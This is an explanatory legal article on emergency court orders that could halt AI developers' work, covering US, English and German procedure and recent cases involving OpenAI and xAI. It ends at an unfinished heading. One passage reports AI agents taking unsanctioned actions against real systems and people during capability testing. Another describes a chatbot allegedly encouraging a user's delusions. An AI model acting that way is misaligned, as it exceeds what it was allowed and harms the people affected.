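# Orders that halt an AI developer's work before it has been heard

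## What an order before a hearing is, and what it could stop

A court can order a company to stop what it is doing before the company knows it has been sued. Lawyers call this an *ex parte* order, from the Latin for "from one side", or an order without notice. The judge considers arguments and evidence only from the party asking for the order (the applicant). The party it binds (the respondent) learns of the order when it receives a copy, and first gets to argue at a later hearing. Judges have long made such orders against people about to empty a bank account or clear a warehouse of counterfeit goods.

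An AI developer could in principle receive such an order too. Researchers and campaigners have proposed limits on what developers may build or release, and a developer could breach some of those limits within days, while an ordinary lawsuit takes months or years. An interim halt is a temporary order to stop specified AI work, such as training a model or offering it to the public, until the court decides the dispute or at least holds its next hearing. The order doesn't decide who is right, but it can cost the developer millions of dollars a day, and the court can grant it on evidence the developer has had no chance to answer.

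### Why courts hear both sides, and when they do not

A court should normally hear the respondent before making an order against it. Lawyers call this rule *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Jamaica, clearly explained the exceptions in *National Commercial Bank Jamaica Ltd v. Olint Corp Ltd* (2009). A Jamaican bank had given a corporate customer weeks of warning that it would close the customer's accounts on 14 January 2008. On 11 January the customer obtained an injunction from a judge without telling the bank.

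Lord Hoffmann, writing for the court, saw no excuse for the failure to give notice. He said a judge should hear an application without notice in only two situations. The first is when a warning would let the respondent defeat the purpose of the order by finishing, copying, moving or hiding the thing in dispute. The second is when there is "literally no time" to give notice before the wrongful act happens. He expected the second to be rare, because an applicant with no time for formal notice can nearly always telephone, and "any notice is better than none." These remarks did not decide the case, because the customer had no arguable claim, but they follow Jamaica's written procedural rules.

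US federal courts combine the two grounds, urgency and secrecy, a little differently. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, printed in full in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, governs the temporary restraining order (TRO), which keeps things as they are for days or weeks. To get one without notice, the applicant must clearly show, by specific sworn facts, that it will suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side can be heard. Harm is irreparable if money awarded later could not make up for it. The applicant's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts made to give notice and the reasons the court should not require it. The applicant must therefore always show urgency, and can offer secrecy as a reason for not giving notice.

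The standard example of secrecy is *In the Matter of Vuitton et Fils S.A.* (1979), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Vuitton had brought 84 actions against sellers of fake handbags and luggage and learned that a seller who heard of a lawsuit would pass the stock to another seller Vuitton could not identify. It asked for an order freezing one seller's stock for a few hours. The trial judge refused because Vuitton's lawyers admitted that they could have given notice. The Second Circuit told him to grant the order, because notice exists to make a fair hearing possible and here it would have left nothing to hold a hearing about. It added that the order should be narrow and brief.

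Later courts have kept that exception narrow. The District of New Hampshire, quoting two appeals courts, described "a very narrow band of cases" in which notice would make the lawsuit pointless. In *Leonard Loh v. Lanston Loh et al* (2025), the District of Nevada said that an applicant must ordinarily show that the other side would have disregarded a direct court order, not merely assert that it would dispose of evidence. A 1984 US statute allows counterfeit goods to be seized without notice if the defendant "would destroy, move, hide" them, but in a Third Circuit case about fake Newport cigarettes, the trial judge declined to make that finding and refused the seizure orders.

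An applicant who wants to halt a large AI developer would have trouble with both grounds. Such a developer has a legal department that can be reached by telephone, so most claims that there was no time to contact it would fail. It also can't easily hide its hardware. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that training at the frontier requires many thousands of advanced chips, which makes projects visible to outsiders. A developer could hide data, however. A trained model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with access can copy them to a machine in another country. The secrecy argument is therefore much stronger for an order against copying weights or deleting logs than for an order against running the computers.

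### No notice, short notice and full notice

Much of the confusion in this area comes from lawyers using "ex parte" for both short notice and no notice. Short notice is a warning of hours or a few days, enough for the respondent to turn up and object but not to prepare properly. No notice means the respondent hears nothing until the order arrives. Both differ from full notice, which is the time the ordinary rules give a respondent to prepare.

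In California an "ex parte" application usually means one made on short notice. Advocate Magazine's *Ex parte applications in personal injury court* says an ordinary motion there needs at least 16 court days' notice, and it treats drastically shortened notice, rather than one-sidedness, as the defining feature of the ex parte procedure. The California Rules of Court's *Rule 3.1203. Time of notice to other parties* (2025) requires the applicant to notify all parties by 10:00 a.m. on the court day before the hearing, unless exceptional circumstances justify shorter notice. The other side can appear and oppose the application, and the California Rules of Court's *Rule 3.1206. Service of papers* (2026) requires those who appear to serve their papers on one another. An applicant can still proceed without giving notice but must justify doing so. The rules reprinted in *Chapter 11 · Law and Motion*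 require a declaration that describes the notice given, the failed attempts to give it, or the reasons why the applicant should not have to give any. This usage is relevant to the California application against OpenAI.

A developer with a day's warning can send a lawyer to tell the judge that the run in question is below the limit, or that it finished last week. Without warning, the developer depends on the applicant's duty of full and frank disclosure, which requires a party who appears alone to tell the judge the facts and arguments against its own application.

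### From application to final decision

An order without notice is the first step in a longer procedure, and the later steps exist largely to make up for the unfairness of the first. The table lists the usual steps in order, with the limits that Rule 65 sets in US federal courts.

| Stage | What happens | Limits under US federal Rule 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The applicant files sworn evidence and asks for the order, alone if it seeks one without notice | The lawyer certifies any efforts to give notice and the reasons for dispensing with it |
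| Order | The judge grants or refuses a TRO | The order states the hour of issue, the harm, why it is irreparable and why there was no notice; it expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for a like period or the respondent agrees to longer |
| Service | The applicant delivers the order to the respondent | The order binds only people who have actual notice of it |
| Return hearing | The respondent is heard for the first time, and the judge continues, changes or ends the order | The court holds the hearing at the earliest possible time; the respondent can ask to end the order sooner, on two days' notice or less |
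| Preliminary injunction or tribunal decision | After hearing both sides, the court or tribunal decides whether the restraint should last until the final decision | A court can issue a preliminary injunction only on notice |
| Final decision | A judgment or arbitral award decides who was right | The court may bring the trial forward and merge it with the injunction hearing |

In a US federal court, the return hearing and the preliminary-injunction hearing are often the same event. The service row deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the work can lawfully continue after the order is signed until the order reaches the people responsible for the work.

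If the parties' contract sends disputes to arbitration, private arbitrators decide them instead of a judge. A temporary order before the final award is called an interim measure, a term international courts also use. The full tribunal can take weeks or months to form, so some arbitration institutions will appoint an emergency arbitrator within a day or two to decide on interim measures. Some rules also allow a preliminary order, a short order that forbids a party to defeat the purpose of a pending request, and a few let the arbitrator make one without notice.

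Courts and arbitrators can both require the applicant to provide security, meaning money or a promise of money to compensate the respondent if the order turns out to have restrained it wrongly.

### The AI work that an order could halt

A judge could not sensibly order a developer to "stop the AI", because the work takes several forms and an interim halt affects each very differently. A useful test comes from the same Jamaican bank case, where the Privy Council said that a judge should take whichever course seems likely to cause the least irremediable prejudice to one side or the other. The judge therefore has to consider what could not be undone after wrongly granting the order or wrongly refusing it.

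A developer ordered to halt a training run loses mostly time and money. During a run, thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation) adjust the model's weights over weeks or months. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which training can resume, so a halt delays the model without destroying it, provided the order leaves time to save one. An order against starting a run is less disruptive, since the chips can do other work and there is no half-trained model to guard. The applicant has the harder task of explaining what irreparable harm comes from training a model that nobody is using yet. One answer is that training fixes the danger in place. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every system built on it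 inherits them. That is a good reason to regulate training, but it is weaker as proof that harm will occur before a hearing can be held.

The applicant has a more concrete case against use inside the company. According to Schwab and colleagues, in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability testing. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A model can evidently do damage before its release. But a ban on all internal use would also stop safety tests whose results a judge might want to see at the return hearing, so such an order needs exceptions.

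The case for acting early is clearest when a developer plans to release a model's weights. Once the weights are on a public server, strangers will copy them and no later judgment can retrieve the copies, so an order that arrives even an hour after the upload is close to worthless. Barnett and Scher expect open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the risks from malicious actors, for instance by helping them build biological weapons. By comparison, an order before the upload delays the release by a few days or weeks, and the developer can still release the same weights later.

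A service that is already running can be switched off and later restored, but much of the harm from the interruption falls on customers who are not in court. Lord Hoffmann's remark that a restraint has consequences for the defendant "and for others" applies with some force to a hospital or a software company that has built its work on the model. But the harm from leaving the service on may also grow each day, so an applicant here can point to more harm than one complaining about a training run.

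### Red lines without a court

An AI red line is an agreed prohibition on a kind of AI behaviour, capability or use. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the best-known appeal for them, was launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 300 prominent signatories. Its examples include bans on developing systems that can replicate themselves without human authorization, and on systems that nobody can immediately shut down after losing control of them. The signatories asked governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026. With 2026 nearly over, no treaty gives any tribunal power over such lines. The campaign's explanation of enforcement begins by acknowledging that AI has no single global authority.

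Existing international agreements address other matters. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which had 21 signatories in June 2026, as the first binding international treaty meant to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Dutch government treaty database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* explains that the convention excludes research and development on systems not yet available for general use, unless testing them could interfere with those values. Most training runs would therefore fall outside it. UN talks on autonomous weapons, one proposed red line, ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer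 robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stricter texts, such as *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, are still only proposals.

An order today would therefore have to rest on national law or on a contract. National law offers little support where an applicant would most want it. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the European Union as one, and found only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The prohibitions they found concern what someone does with a system nearly four times more often than what a system can do. An applicant could therefore probably find a legal basis for an order against a harmful service more easily than for one against a training run. A contract could supply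 the missing basis, for example if a funder or a supplier of computing power had made the developer promise to stay below a stated limit.

### A worked case

Suppose that a developer has agreed to such a limit on the computation used to train a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold above which development would need rigorous oversight, and California's Senate Bill 53 already uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to define the frontier models it regulates, although crossing it brings duties rather than a ban. Suppose also that the applicant alleges that the developer is training a model above the agreed limit and that 72 hours of the run remain.

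The applicant's evidence is an insider's statement and readings of the data centre's electricity use. Outsiders will probably have to rely on evidence like this because, according to Just Security, no credible mechanisms exist to verify claims about training runs.

The run uses 100,000 accelerators. At an assumed $3 an hour each, the computing costs $300,000 an hour, or $7.2 million a day, so the remaining 72 hours would cost $21.6 million. That is a rough estimate of the developer's loss from a halt. The loss would be smaller if the developer could use the chips for other work, and larger if the delay lost it customers.

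Three days is short for a lawsuit but long enough to telephone the developer, so urgency alone supports giving short notice here rather than none. How short the notice must be depends on when the 72 hours begin. If they begin on a Monday morning, an applicant in California can give notice before ten and be heard on Tuesday. If they begin on a Friday evening, the notice deadline for a Monday hearing has already passed and the run will be over before a Tuesday hearing, so the applicant has to ask the court to accept shorter notice. To justify giving no notice at all, the applicant would need evidence that this particular developer, once warned, would defy a court order by copying the weights out of reach or wiping the records.

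## Getting a restraining order from a court

A court can act on the day it receives an application, and it can punish a developer that disobeys. An applicant in a hurry usually goes to court first for these reasons, unless a contract sends the dispute to arbitration. In a US federal court, Rule 65(b) governs the application, and most of the work is preparing the papers required before a judge will look at the case.

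### The steps in a US federal court

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order (TRO) only as part of a lawsuit, so the applicant files a complaint with a legal claim against the developer and asks for the TRO at the same time. The applicant also needs standing, a personal stake in the dispute. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the US Supreme Court defined this as a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could prevent or repair. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court added that a future injury must be "certainly impending". Federal courts ordinarily refuse to hear complaints about a danger that the applicant shares with everyone else, such as a new model's possible threat to humanity.

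The applicant must also supply sworn facts, either in an affidavit (a witness's signed statement under oath) or in a verified complaint, whose author swears that its factual statements are true. The text printed by the University of Iowa requires an injury "to the movant", so harm to the public at large is not enough for a private applicant. The injury must also come before the developer can be heard, which may mean before the next morning if the company has lawyers on call. Swearing only that a model is dangerous meets neither requirement. An engineer would come much closer by swearing that the developer will upload the weights at six that evening and that they contain the applicant's trade secrets.

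The lawyer's certificate describes efforts to give notice and the reasons for not requiring it. It should include names and times, such as a call to the developer's general counsel at 2:10 and an email with the draft papers at 2:30. State courts have their own versions of the rule. Minnesota's *Rule 65. Injunctions* (Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes) joins the efforts and the reasons with "or", so a lawyer there can apparently give reasons alone.

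If the judge agrees, the order is issued with the hour written on it. The hour can matter a great deal in an AI case, because an upload that finished at 4:40 does not breach an order issued at 5:15. The clerk then enters the order in the court's record, and the 14-day limit runs from that entry.

### How strong the case must be

Rule 65 covers the paperwork but leaves the strength of the case to the courts. Justia's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (2008) reprints the opinion in which the Supreme Court stated the test that federal courts now use. An environmental group had sued to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises off southern California, because the noise might injure whales and dolphins. The Court said that an applicant must establish four things:

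- it is likely to succeed on the merits, meaning to win the case in the end;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of equities (the hardship to each side) tips in its favor;
- the order is in the public interest.

*Winter* concerned a preliminary injunction, but courts generally apply the same four factors to a TRO. Lawfare illustrates irreparable harm with a former employee who threatens to publish a company's trade secrets. The company might win damages later, but it could not make the information secret again. Publishing a model's weights would be similar.

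The lower courts in *Winter* had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm, and the Supreme Court held that this was too lenient. The second factor is a serious problem for anyone trying to enforce an AI red line, because much of the argument for red lines concerns harm that is unlikely in any one case but enormous if it happens. Someone who thinks a training run carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe could reasonably want it stopped but would still fail the test as the Court wrote it.

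One remark in *Winter*, however, could support an order against an AI developer. The Court found it relevant that the Navy had used this sonar for 40 years and was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". A developer training a larger model than anyone has trained before is closer to that description. But the remark concerned a statute meant to make federal agencies study environmental effects before they act, and it is uncertain how far a judge would apply it to a private company with no such duty.

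The Navy won mainly on the last two factors. The Court accepted senior officers' sworn predictions that the restrictions would spoil the training, and rejected the lower court's view that they were speculative. A developer's executives can't expect the same deference, although a developer that supplies the armed forces might be able to file a statement from an official who would receive it. The Court also noted that the plaintiffs claimed the Navy had to write an environmental impact statement, not that it had to stop using sonar. It saw no basis for halting the exercises in the meantime when doing so credibly threatened national security. A developer accused of failing to publish a safety plan would surely make a similar argument.

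Some courts soften the test with a sliding scale, on which a strong showing on one factor makes up for a weaker showing on another. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, kept a form of it after *Winter*. Under *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (Fletcher and Mosman, 2011), an applicant there can get an injunction by raising "serious questions going to the merits" if the balance of hardships tips sharply its way and it meets the other two factors. The case concerned logging in a burned Montana forest. The trial judge refused an injunction in August 2009, and the loggers started a week later and had cut about 49 percent of the planned timber before winter stopped them. The Ninth Circuit ordered the injunction the following June.

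Appeals courts disagree about whether the sliding scale still applies after *Winter*. Fletcher and Mosman counted the Second and Seventh Circuits in favor and the Fourth against. In the Seventh Circuit's version, the more net harm an injunction can prevent, the weaker the legal claim can be. But the sliding scale helps an applicant who is unsure of the law much more than one who is unsure of the harm, because *Winter* still requires likely harm. In California, an applicant with a debatable contract claim and solid proof of an upload tonight has a reasonable chance of getting an order, while one with a clear breach of contract and a small risk of disaster has a poor chance, at least if it relies on the disaster.

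The Fourth Circuit may have made these orders even harder to get. National Law Review's *A Recent Fourth Circuit Opinion Signals a Potential Shift in Preliminary Injunction* (2025) describes a decision that overturned an injunction and set out a framework that could change how judges weigh these requests. Under any framework, an applicant against an AI developer usually has to win several separate points, for instance that it has standing, that its reading of the limit is correct, and that the developer crossed that limit. If the applicant has a 70 percent chance on each of these three points and they are independent, its chance of winning all three is only 34 percent.

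### Whose right is the developer violating?

An applicant for a restraining order needs a legal claim, and finding one is the first obstacle in AI cases. The claim has to come from national law or a contract, so what applicants can ask for depends heavily on who they are.

A private plaintiff has the best chance if it has a contract with the developer. In the worked case, the other party to the developer's agreement can sue for breach, but it must explain why money, the normal remedy, would not be enough. Well-drafted contracts often say that a breach will cause irreparable harm, which judges treat as evidence but not as binding. A member of the public with no contract might sue over privacy, copyright or a personal injury, but the order would have to fit that injury. For example, a singer whose voice a model imitates could perhaps stop the imitation, but probably not the next training run.

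A competitor, unlike an ordinary plaintiff, can sue over misleading commercial claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark and false-advertising statute. Since 2020, courts have presumed irreparable harm when the competitor shows it will probably win. A rival could therefore challenge a developer's false statement that its model had passed certain safety tests, but the natural remedy is an order to stop the advertising, which would leave the model running. A trade-secret claim can lead to a broader order, because a court can forbid the use of stolen code or data. Judges will also notice that a competitor profits from any delay to its rival.

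State attorneys general can sue under consumer-protection statutes without showing that they lost anything. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court stop any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant when a statute expressly provides for an injunction and a public authority shows that it will probably win. This standard is far easier to meet than the one in *Winter*. But consumer law applies much more readily to a service that people already use than to a model still in training. An attorney general who wanted to stop a training run would probably need to point to a public promise, such as a developer's published commitment not to train beyond a stated limit, and argue that breaking it deceived customers.

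A government acting under an AI statute would be in the strongest position, because the legislature has already decided that the conduct is unlawful. But few AI statutes both prohibit the relevant conduct and empower the government to obtain an injunction.

| Law | Who can act | What the law expressly allows | Main limit for an urgent halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Senate Bill 53, on frontier models | The state attorney general; employees who report risks | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation; injunctions against retaliation for employees | No express power to halt training or release |
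| California Senate Bill 243, on companion chatbots | A person injured by a violation | Injunctions and damages | Covers only chatbots designed for companionship |
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | The state attorney general | Injunctions against further violations, and penalties | The developer first gets 60 days to correct the violation |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, without going to court | Requests to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, backed by fines | Concerns making a model available, not training it |

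The Texas act comes closest to a red-line statute enforceable by injunction. It forbids, among other things, developing an AI system with the intent of encouraging self-harm or crime. But the attorney general must notify the developer in writing and wait 60 days before suing, which makes the act useless in an emergency. California's Senate Bill 53 doesn't mention injunctions, but the attorney general could try to get one by treating a violation as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Even if that worked, the bill mostly requires developers to publish and report things, so an order halting their work would raise the same mismatch between duty and remedy that troubled the Supreme Court in *Winter*.

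Legislators have considered stronger laws. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general seek injunctions against developers of the largest models. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, provided for injunctions and banned deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's disclosure rules.

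### England and Germany

English judges can act on a weaker case than American ones. Part 25 of the Civil Procedure Rules, rewritten in 2025, allows a temporary order without notice if there are good reasons not to give notice, and the applicant's evidence has to state them. In an emergency, applicants can apply before starting the lawsuit if they promise to start it immediately. At night or on a weekend, the applicant's lawyer calls the Royal Courts of Justice in London and asks for the duty judge, who can hear the application by telephone.

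The House of Lords held in *American Cyanamid v. Ethicon* (1975) that an applicant needs to show only a serious question to be tried on the merits. The judge then considers whether damages would adequately compensate either side and, if not, where the balance of convenience lies. An applicant with an arguable contract claim and proof that an upload will happen tonight would probably do better in London than in a court that follows the Fourth Circuit.

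In Germany, a respondent may know an order is coming even if there is no oral hearing. Section 937 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a court decide urgent cases from written submissions, and section 944 lets the presiding judge decide alone when the matter can't wait for the full panel. The applicant has to show that the facts are more likely true than not, and a sworn statement can be enough. Since two Federal Constitutional Court decisions in 2018, judges should normally make sure that the respondent has had a chance to answer in writing, often in reply to the applicant's warning letter.

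Under German law, a company that expects someone to apply for an order against it can also file a protective brief (*Schutzschrift*) in a national electronic register. The brief stays there for six months, and the civil courts must take account of it. An AI developer planning a controversial release could do this quite cheaply, and a judge asked at short notice to stop the release would then have both sides' arguments. US federal procedure has no equivalent register.

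### How fast a court can act

Recent US deportation cases show how quickly a court can issue a TRO. In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, to deport Venezuelans whom the government accused of belonging to a gang. According to the law professor Steve Vladeck, Chief Judge James Boasberg in Washington issued two TROs on the day Trump's proclamation became public. The government did not turn around the planes already in the air, which Vladeck calls defiance. Three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended the TROs by five votes to four, ruling that the detainees should have brought a different kind of lawsuit in the districts where the government held them. A court can therefore issue an order within hours, but the order can still fail if the respondent ignores it or if it rests on the wrong legal basis.

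The detainees' lawyers filed again in Texas, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025) gives the timetable. On 17 April the trial judge refused a temporary restraining order, and the detainees said officials told them hours later that they would leave "tonight or tomorrow". That evening their lawyers phoned the court and asked to speak to the judge. He refused, because judges generally may not discuss a case with only one side, and said the government would have 24 hours to answer any emergency motion.

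The lawyers requested a restraining order at 12:34 a.m. on 18 April. At 12:48 p.m. they asked for a ruling by 1:30, and at 3:02 p.m. they appealed. They also applied to the Supreme Court. At a hearing in Washington that evening, the government promised not to deport the group that day but reserved the right to begin the next day. Deportations could therefore have begun at midnight in Texas, 34 minutes before the government's answer to the request was due.

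The Supreme Court issued its *Order in Pending Case* (2025) eight minutes before midnight, Texas time. The order directed the government not to remove any member of the group from the country "until further order of this Court".

Justice Alito (2025), joined by Justice Thomas, dissented in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*. He objected that the Court had acted within eight hours of receiving the application, "without hearing from the opposing party" and without waiting for the appeals court, which was about to rule. He thought the detainees' papers offered little concrete support for the claim that deportation was imminent, and he doubted that the Court had jurisdiction.

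In May a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court answered him, holding that the trial judge's failure to rule for 14 hours and 28 minutes had the practical effect of refusing an injunction, so the detainees could appeal. The Court continued the ban on deporting the group under the 1798 act and held that about 24 hours' notice of deportation, with no information on how to contest it, was not enough. It expressly did not decide whether the president could use the act in this way.

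No court settled that question in this case. A three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, held the proclamation unlawful in September 2025, but the full court set that ruling aside. In August 2026 the full court dismissed the appeal as moot because the government had by then deported the three named detainees under ordinary immigration law. According to Vladeck, the government has deported nobody under the 1798 act since 15 March 2025. A temporary order, issued overnight to preserve the case, thus had most of the effect of a final judgment.

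This case supports an application to stop a release of weights better than one to stop a training run. The government had said it could not bring back a person it had mistakenly deported to a prison in El Salvador, and it had given the earliest hour at which it might act. Published weights are just as hard to retrieve, and a developer may well announce its release date. An applicant seeking to stop a training run already under way would seldom have such a clear deadline or such a helpful statement from the other side. The government also knew about the case and had lawyers in court on the same subject that evening, so the order did not take it by surprise, although the Court acted before hearing from it.

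### When the applicant has caused the urgency

A court that can act overnight will want to know why the applicant did not come sooner. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, learned this in July 2026, when it sought a TRO itself, against a Minnesota law on "nudification". MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the law as a ban on letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photo did not show. The governor signed the law in May, and it was due to take effect on 1 August. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violated freedom of speech, and asked for the TRO two days later.

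In *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, Judge Donovan Frank (2026) refused to grant xAI a restraining order on 31 July. xAI had filed its motion "nearly three months after the law was signed", and he wrote that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate." He had asked the two sides to agree to keep things as they were until a normal hearing. When they could not, he set an expedited hearing for 19 August.

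xAI's delay counted against it again on 4 September, when Frank also denied a preliminary injunction. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), a press release from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes him as saying that a company which "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have acted more quickly. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest strongly favored the state. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he ruled on these grounds without discussing whether xAI was likely to win on free speech.

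On Techdirt's *preliminary injunction* page, Mike Masnick called the first ruling a bit odd. He pointed out that companies often challenge new laws at the last minute, and that xAI faced penalties of $500,000 for each "access, download, or use" from the day the law took effect. The objection is fair, since suing late doesn't reduce the penalties. But Masnick also noted that xAI had said it would have to restrict its image-editing features on 1 August, and that two days later he could find no announcement of any change, which made its claim of immediate harm less convincing.

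Frank was following the trend in his circuit. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Eighth Circuit held that a state legislator had undercut her claim of urgency by waiting 16 months to challenge a law on election deepfakes. But on 2 October 2026, the same court suspended the nudification law while xAI appeals, in a one-sentence order without reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

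An applicant against an AI developer can easily run into the same problem. Suppose the run in the worked case lasts 90 days and the insider told the applicant about it in the first week. With 72 hours left, the applicant has waited about 80 days, almost exactly as long as xAI waited to sue after the governor signed the law. The developer will also ask what harm the last three days can do that the first 87 did not. If the insider came forward only yesterday, the affidavit should say so and give the date the applicant learned each important fact.

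Applying early is also risky, because the harm is still distant at the start of a run and a judge may find it speculative. An applicant who learns of the run in its first week should therefore file an ordinary motion with full notice right away and save the emergency application for new evidence, such as a sudden change in the release date.

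## What courts have done when asked to stop AI developers

Judges have so far made only narrow orders against AI developers. A San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man out of his ChatGPT account, a Hamburg court told xAI to stop its chatbot from repeating one false statement, and two federal judges in California stopped OpenAI from using product names. None of these orders halted the training or release of a model. Applicants have asked for much more. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, and the request was still undecided in mid-November 2026.

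### A user who wanted a model left unchanged

On 4 March 2026 Seth Brunell asked a Vermont court to stop OpenAI from altering the model behind ChatGPT, and to do so before hearing from the company. He said he had found four entities, called Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, in the software, and that a planned update would harm or erase them. Judge Daniel Richardson refused the request at 6:09 that evening.

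Richardson gave his reasons in the Vermont Superior Court's *Entry Regarding Motion* (2026). Brunell lacked standing because he mostly complained of harm to the four entities, and nothing in law connected him to them. To act for them, he would have had to show that they were autonomous beings, that their rights outweighed OpenAI's right to control its software, and that they could appoint him. Even then, he could not have argued their case in court because he was not a lawyer. Brunell also claimed to have lost income he said he earned through ChatGPT, but he offered no evidence of that income, and losing it would not have been irreparable harm.

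Richardson added that "at the very least" the claims needed a hearing at which OpenAI could reply. He promised to hold one once Brunell had delivered the court papers to the company. He refused to act before OpenAI had been notified, but left the request for an injunction undecided.

Brunell's claim is eccentric, but it is the clearest request among the American cases to interfere with a model without hearing the developer, and a more conventional applicant would face some of the same questions. A software update can be reversed if the developer keeps the old weights. An applicant who fears losing a model for good should therefore ask the court to make the developer save a copy, which would cost the developer very little, rather than to block the update. Brunell would still have lacked standing, but a researcher or business customer with a contract might get such an order.

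### One man's ChatGPT account

A woman suing as Jane Doe made a far more modest request in San Francisco the next month, and much of it succeeded. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), by her lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that her former boyfriend came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had cured sleep apnea and that she was manipulating him. It alleges that he used the chatbot to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. It also alleges that he left her threatening voicemails and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat.

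In August 2025 OpenAI's safety system flagged the user's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company shut the account down. OpenAI upheld the ban when he appealed, then reversed the decision the next day and apologized for the inconvenience. In November Doe reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, took no action that she could see. In January 2026 police arrested him on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat. A criminal court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but on 8 April a judge ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him there from jail.

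Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI's lawyers that day. On Thursday 9 April, before 10:00 a.m., they emailed notice that they would apply for a TRO on Monday morning. California's rule would have let them give notice as late as Friday. The application was "ex parte" only in the Californian sense, meaning that it was made on short notice. OpenAI's lawyers replied on Thursday that they would appear, and later that day offered to suspend the account "pending a full review" and to take some steps to stop the man from opening another. OpenAI says it had suspended the account on 8 April, as soon as it learned of the situation.

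Doe wanted more than a suspension. She asked the court to order OpenAI to:

- deny the man access to all its products and make sure he had not opened new accounts;
- tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT;
- warn the police and any other likely victims if his chats showed that he was a threat;
- preserve his complete chat logs and hand them over to her;
- answer targeted requests for evidence before the next hearing, including internal messages about why it had restored his account.

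She also asked the court to excuse her from providing security, on the ground that OpenAI would lose no money by complying.

Judge Harold Kahn ruled at the hearing on 13 April, four days after OpenAI received notice. He ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until 6 May, when the court would decide on a longer injunction, and to give the chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The report mentions no order to alert Doe to attempted logins or to warn the police or other possible victims. It is unclear whether the court extended the lock on 6 May.

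Kahn's reasons are not reported, but the order's appeal is easy to see. California's state courts use a sliding scale too, and the balance of harm strongly favored Doe. She described threats to her life, while her lawyers argued that locking one account would not harm OpenAI and that the company does it routinely. OpenAI had also accepted the main point by suspending the account before the hearing. But it had previously lifted a ban on the same man within a day of upholding it, and the order barred it from doing so again before 6 May without the judge's permission.

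The duty to warn people would have been much harder to enforce. OpenAI's staff would have had to read the logs and decide whom the man threatened and how seriously, and a judge could not easily have checked whether they had done so properly. I would guess this is why Bloomberg Law reports only the lock and the logs.

Jay Edelson, one of Doe's lawyers, said that the judge took less than one business day "to do what OpenAI refused to do for months." This is a little unfair about the last few days, since OpenAI had suspended the account before Kahn ruled. Doe applied within two days of the release order, so she was not open to the Minnesota judge's criticism of xAI, that its own delay showed there was no emergency.

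The man was not a party to the case. In their application, Doe's lawyers described giving notice to OpenAI but did not say that anyone had told him. He lost access to a service he had used heavily, which raises a free-speech question, and his private conversations went to the lawyers of the woman he had allegedly threatened. A court could later restore his account but could not undo that disclosure, so the most lasting effect of the temporary order fell on someone who was absent from the proceeding. OpenAI had little reason to argue for him. If a judge ordered a model shut down, many more customers would be in the same position.

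### Florida's request to stop new models

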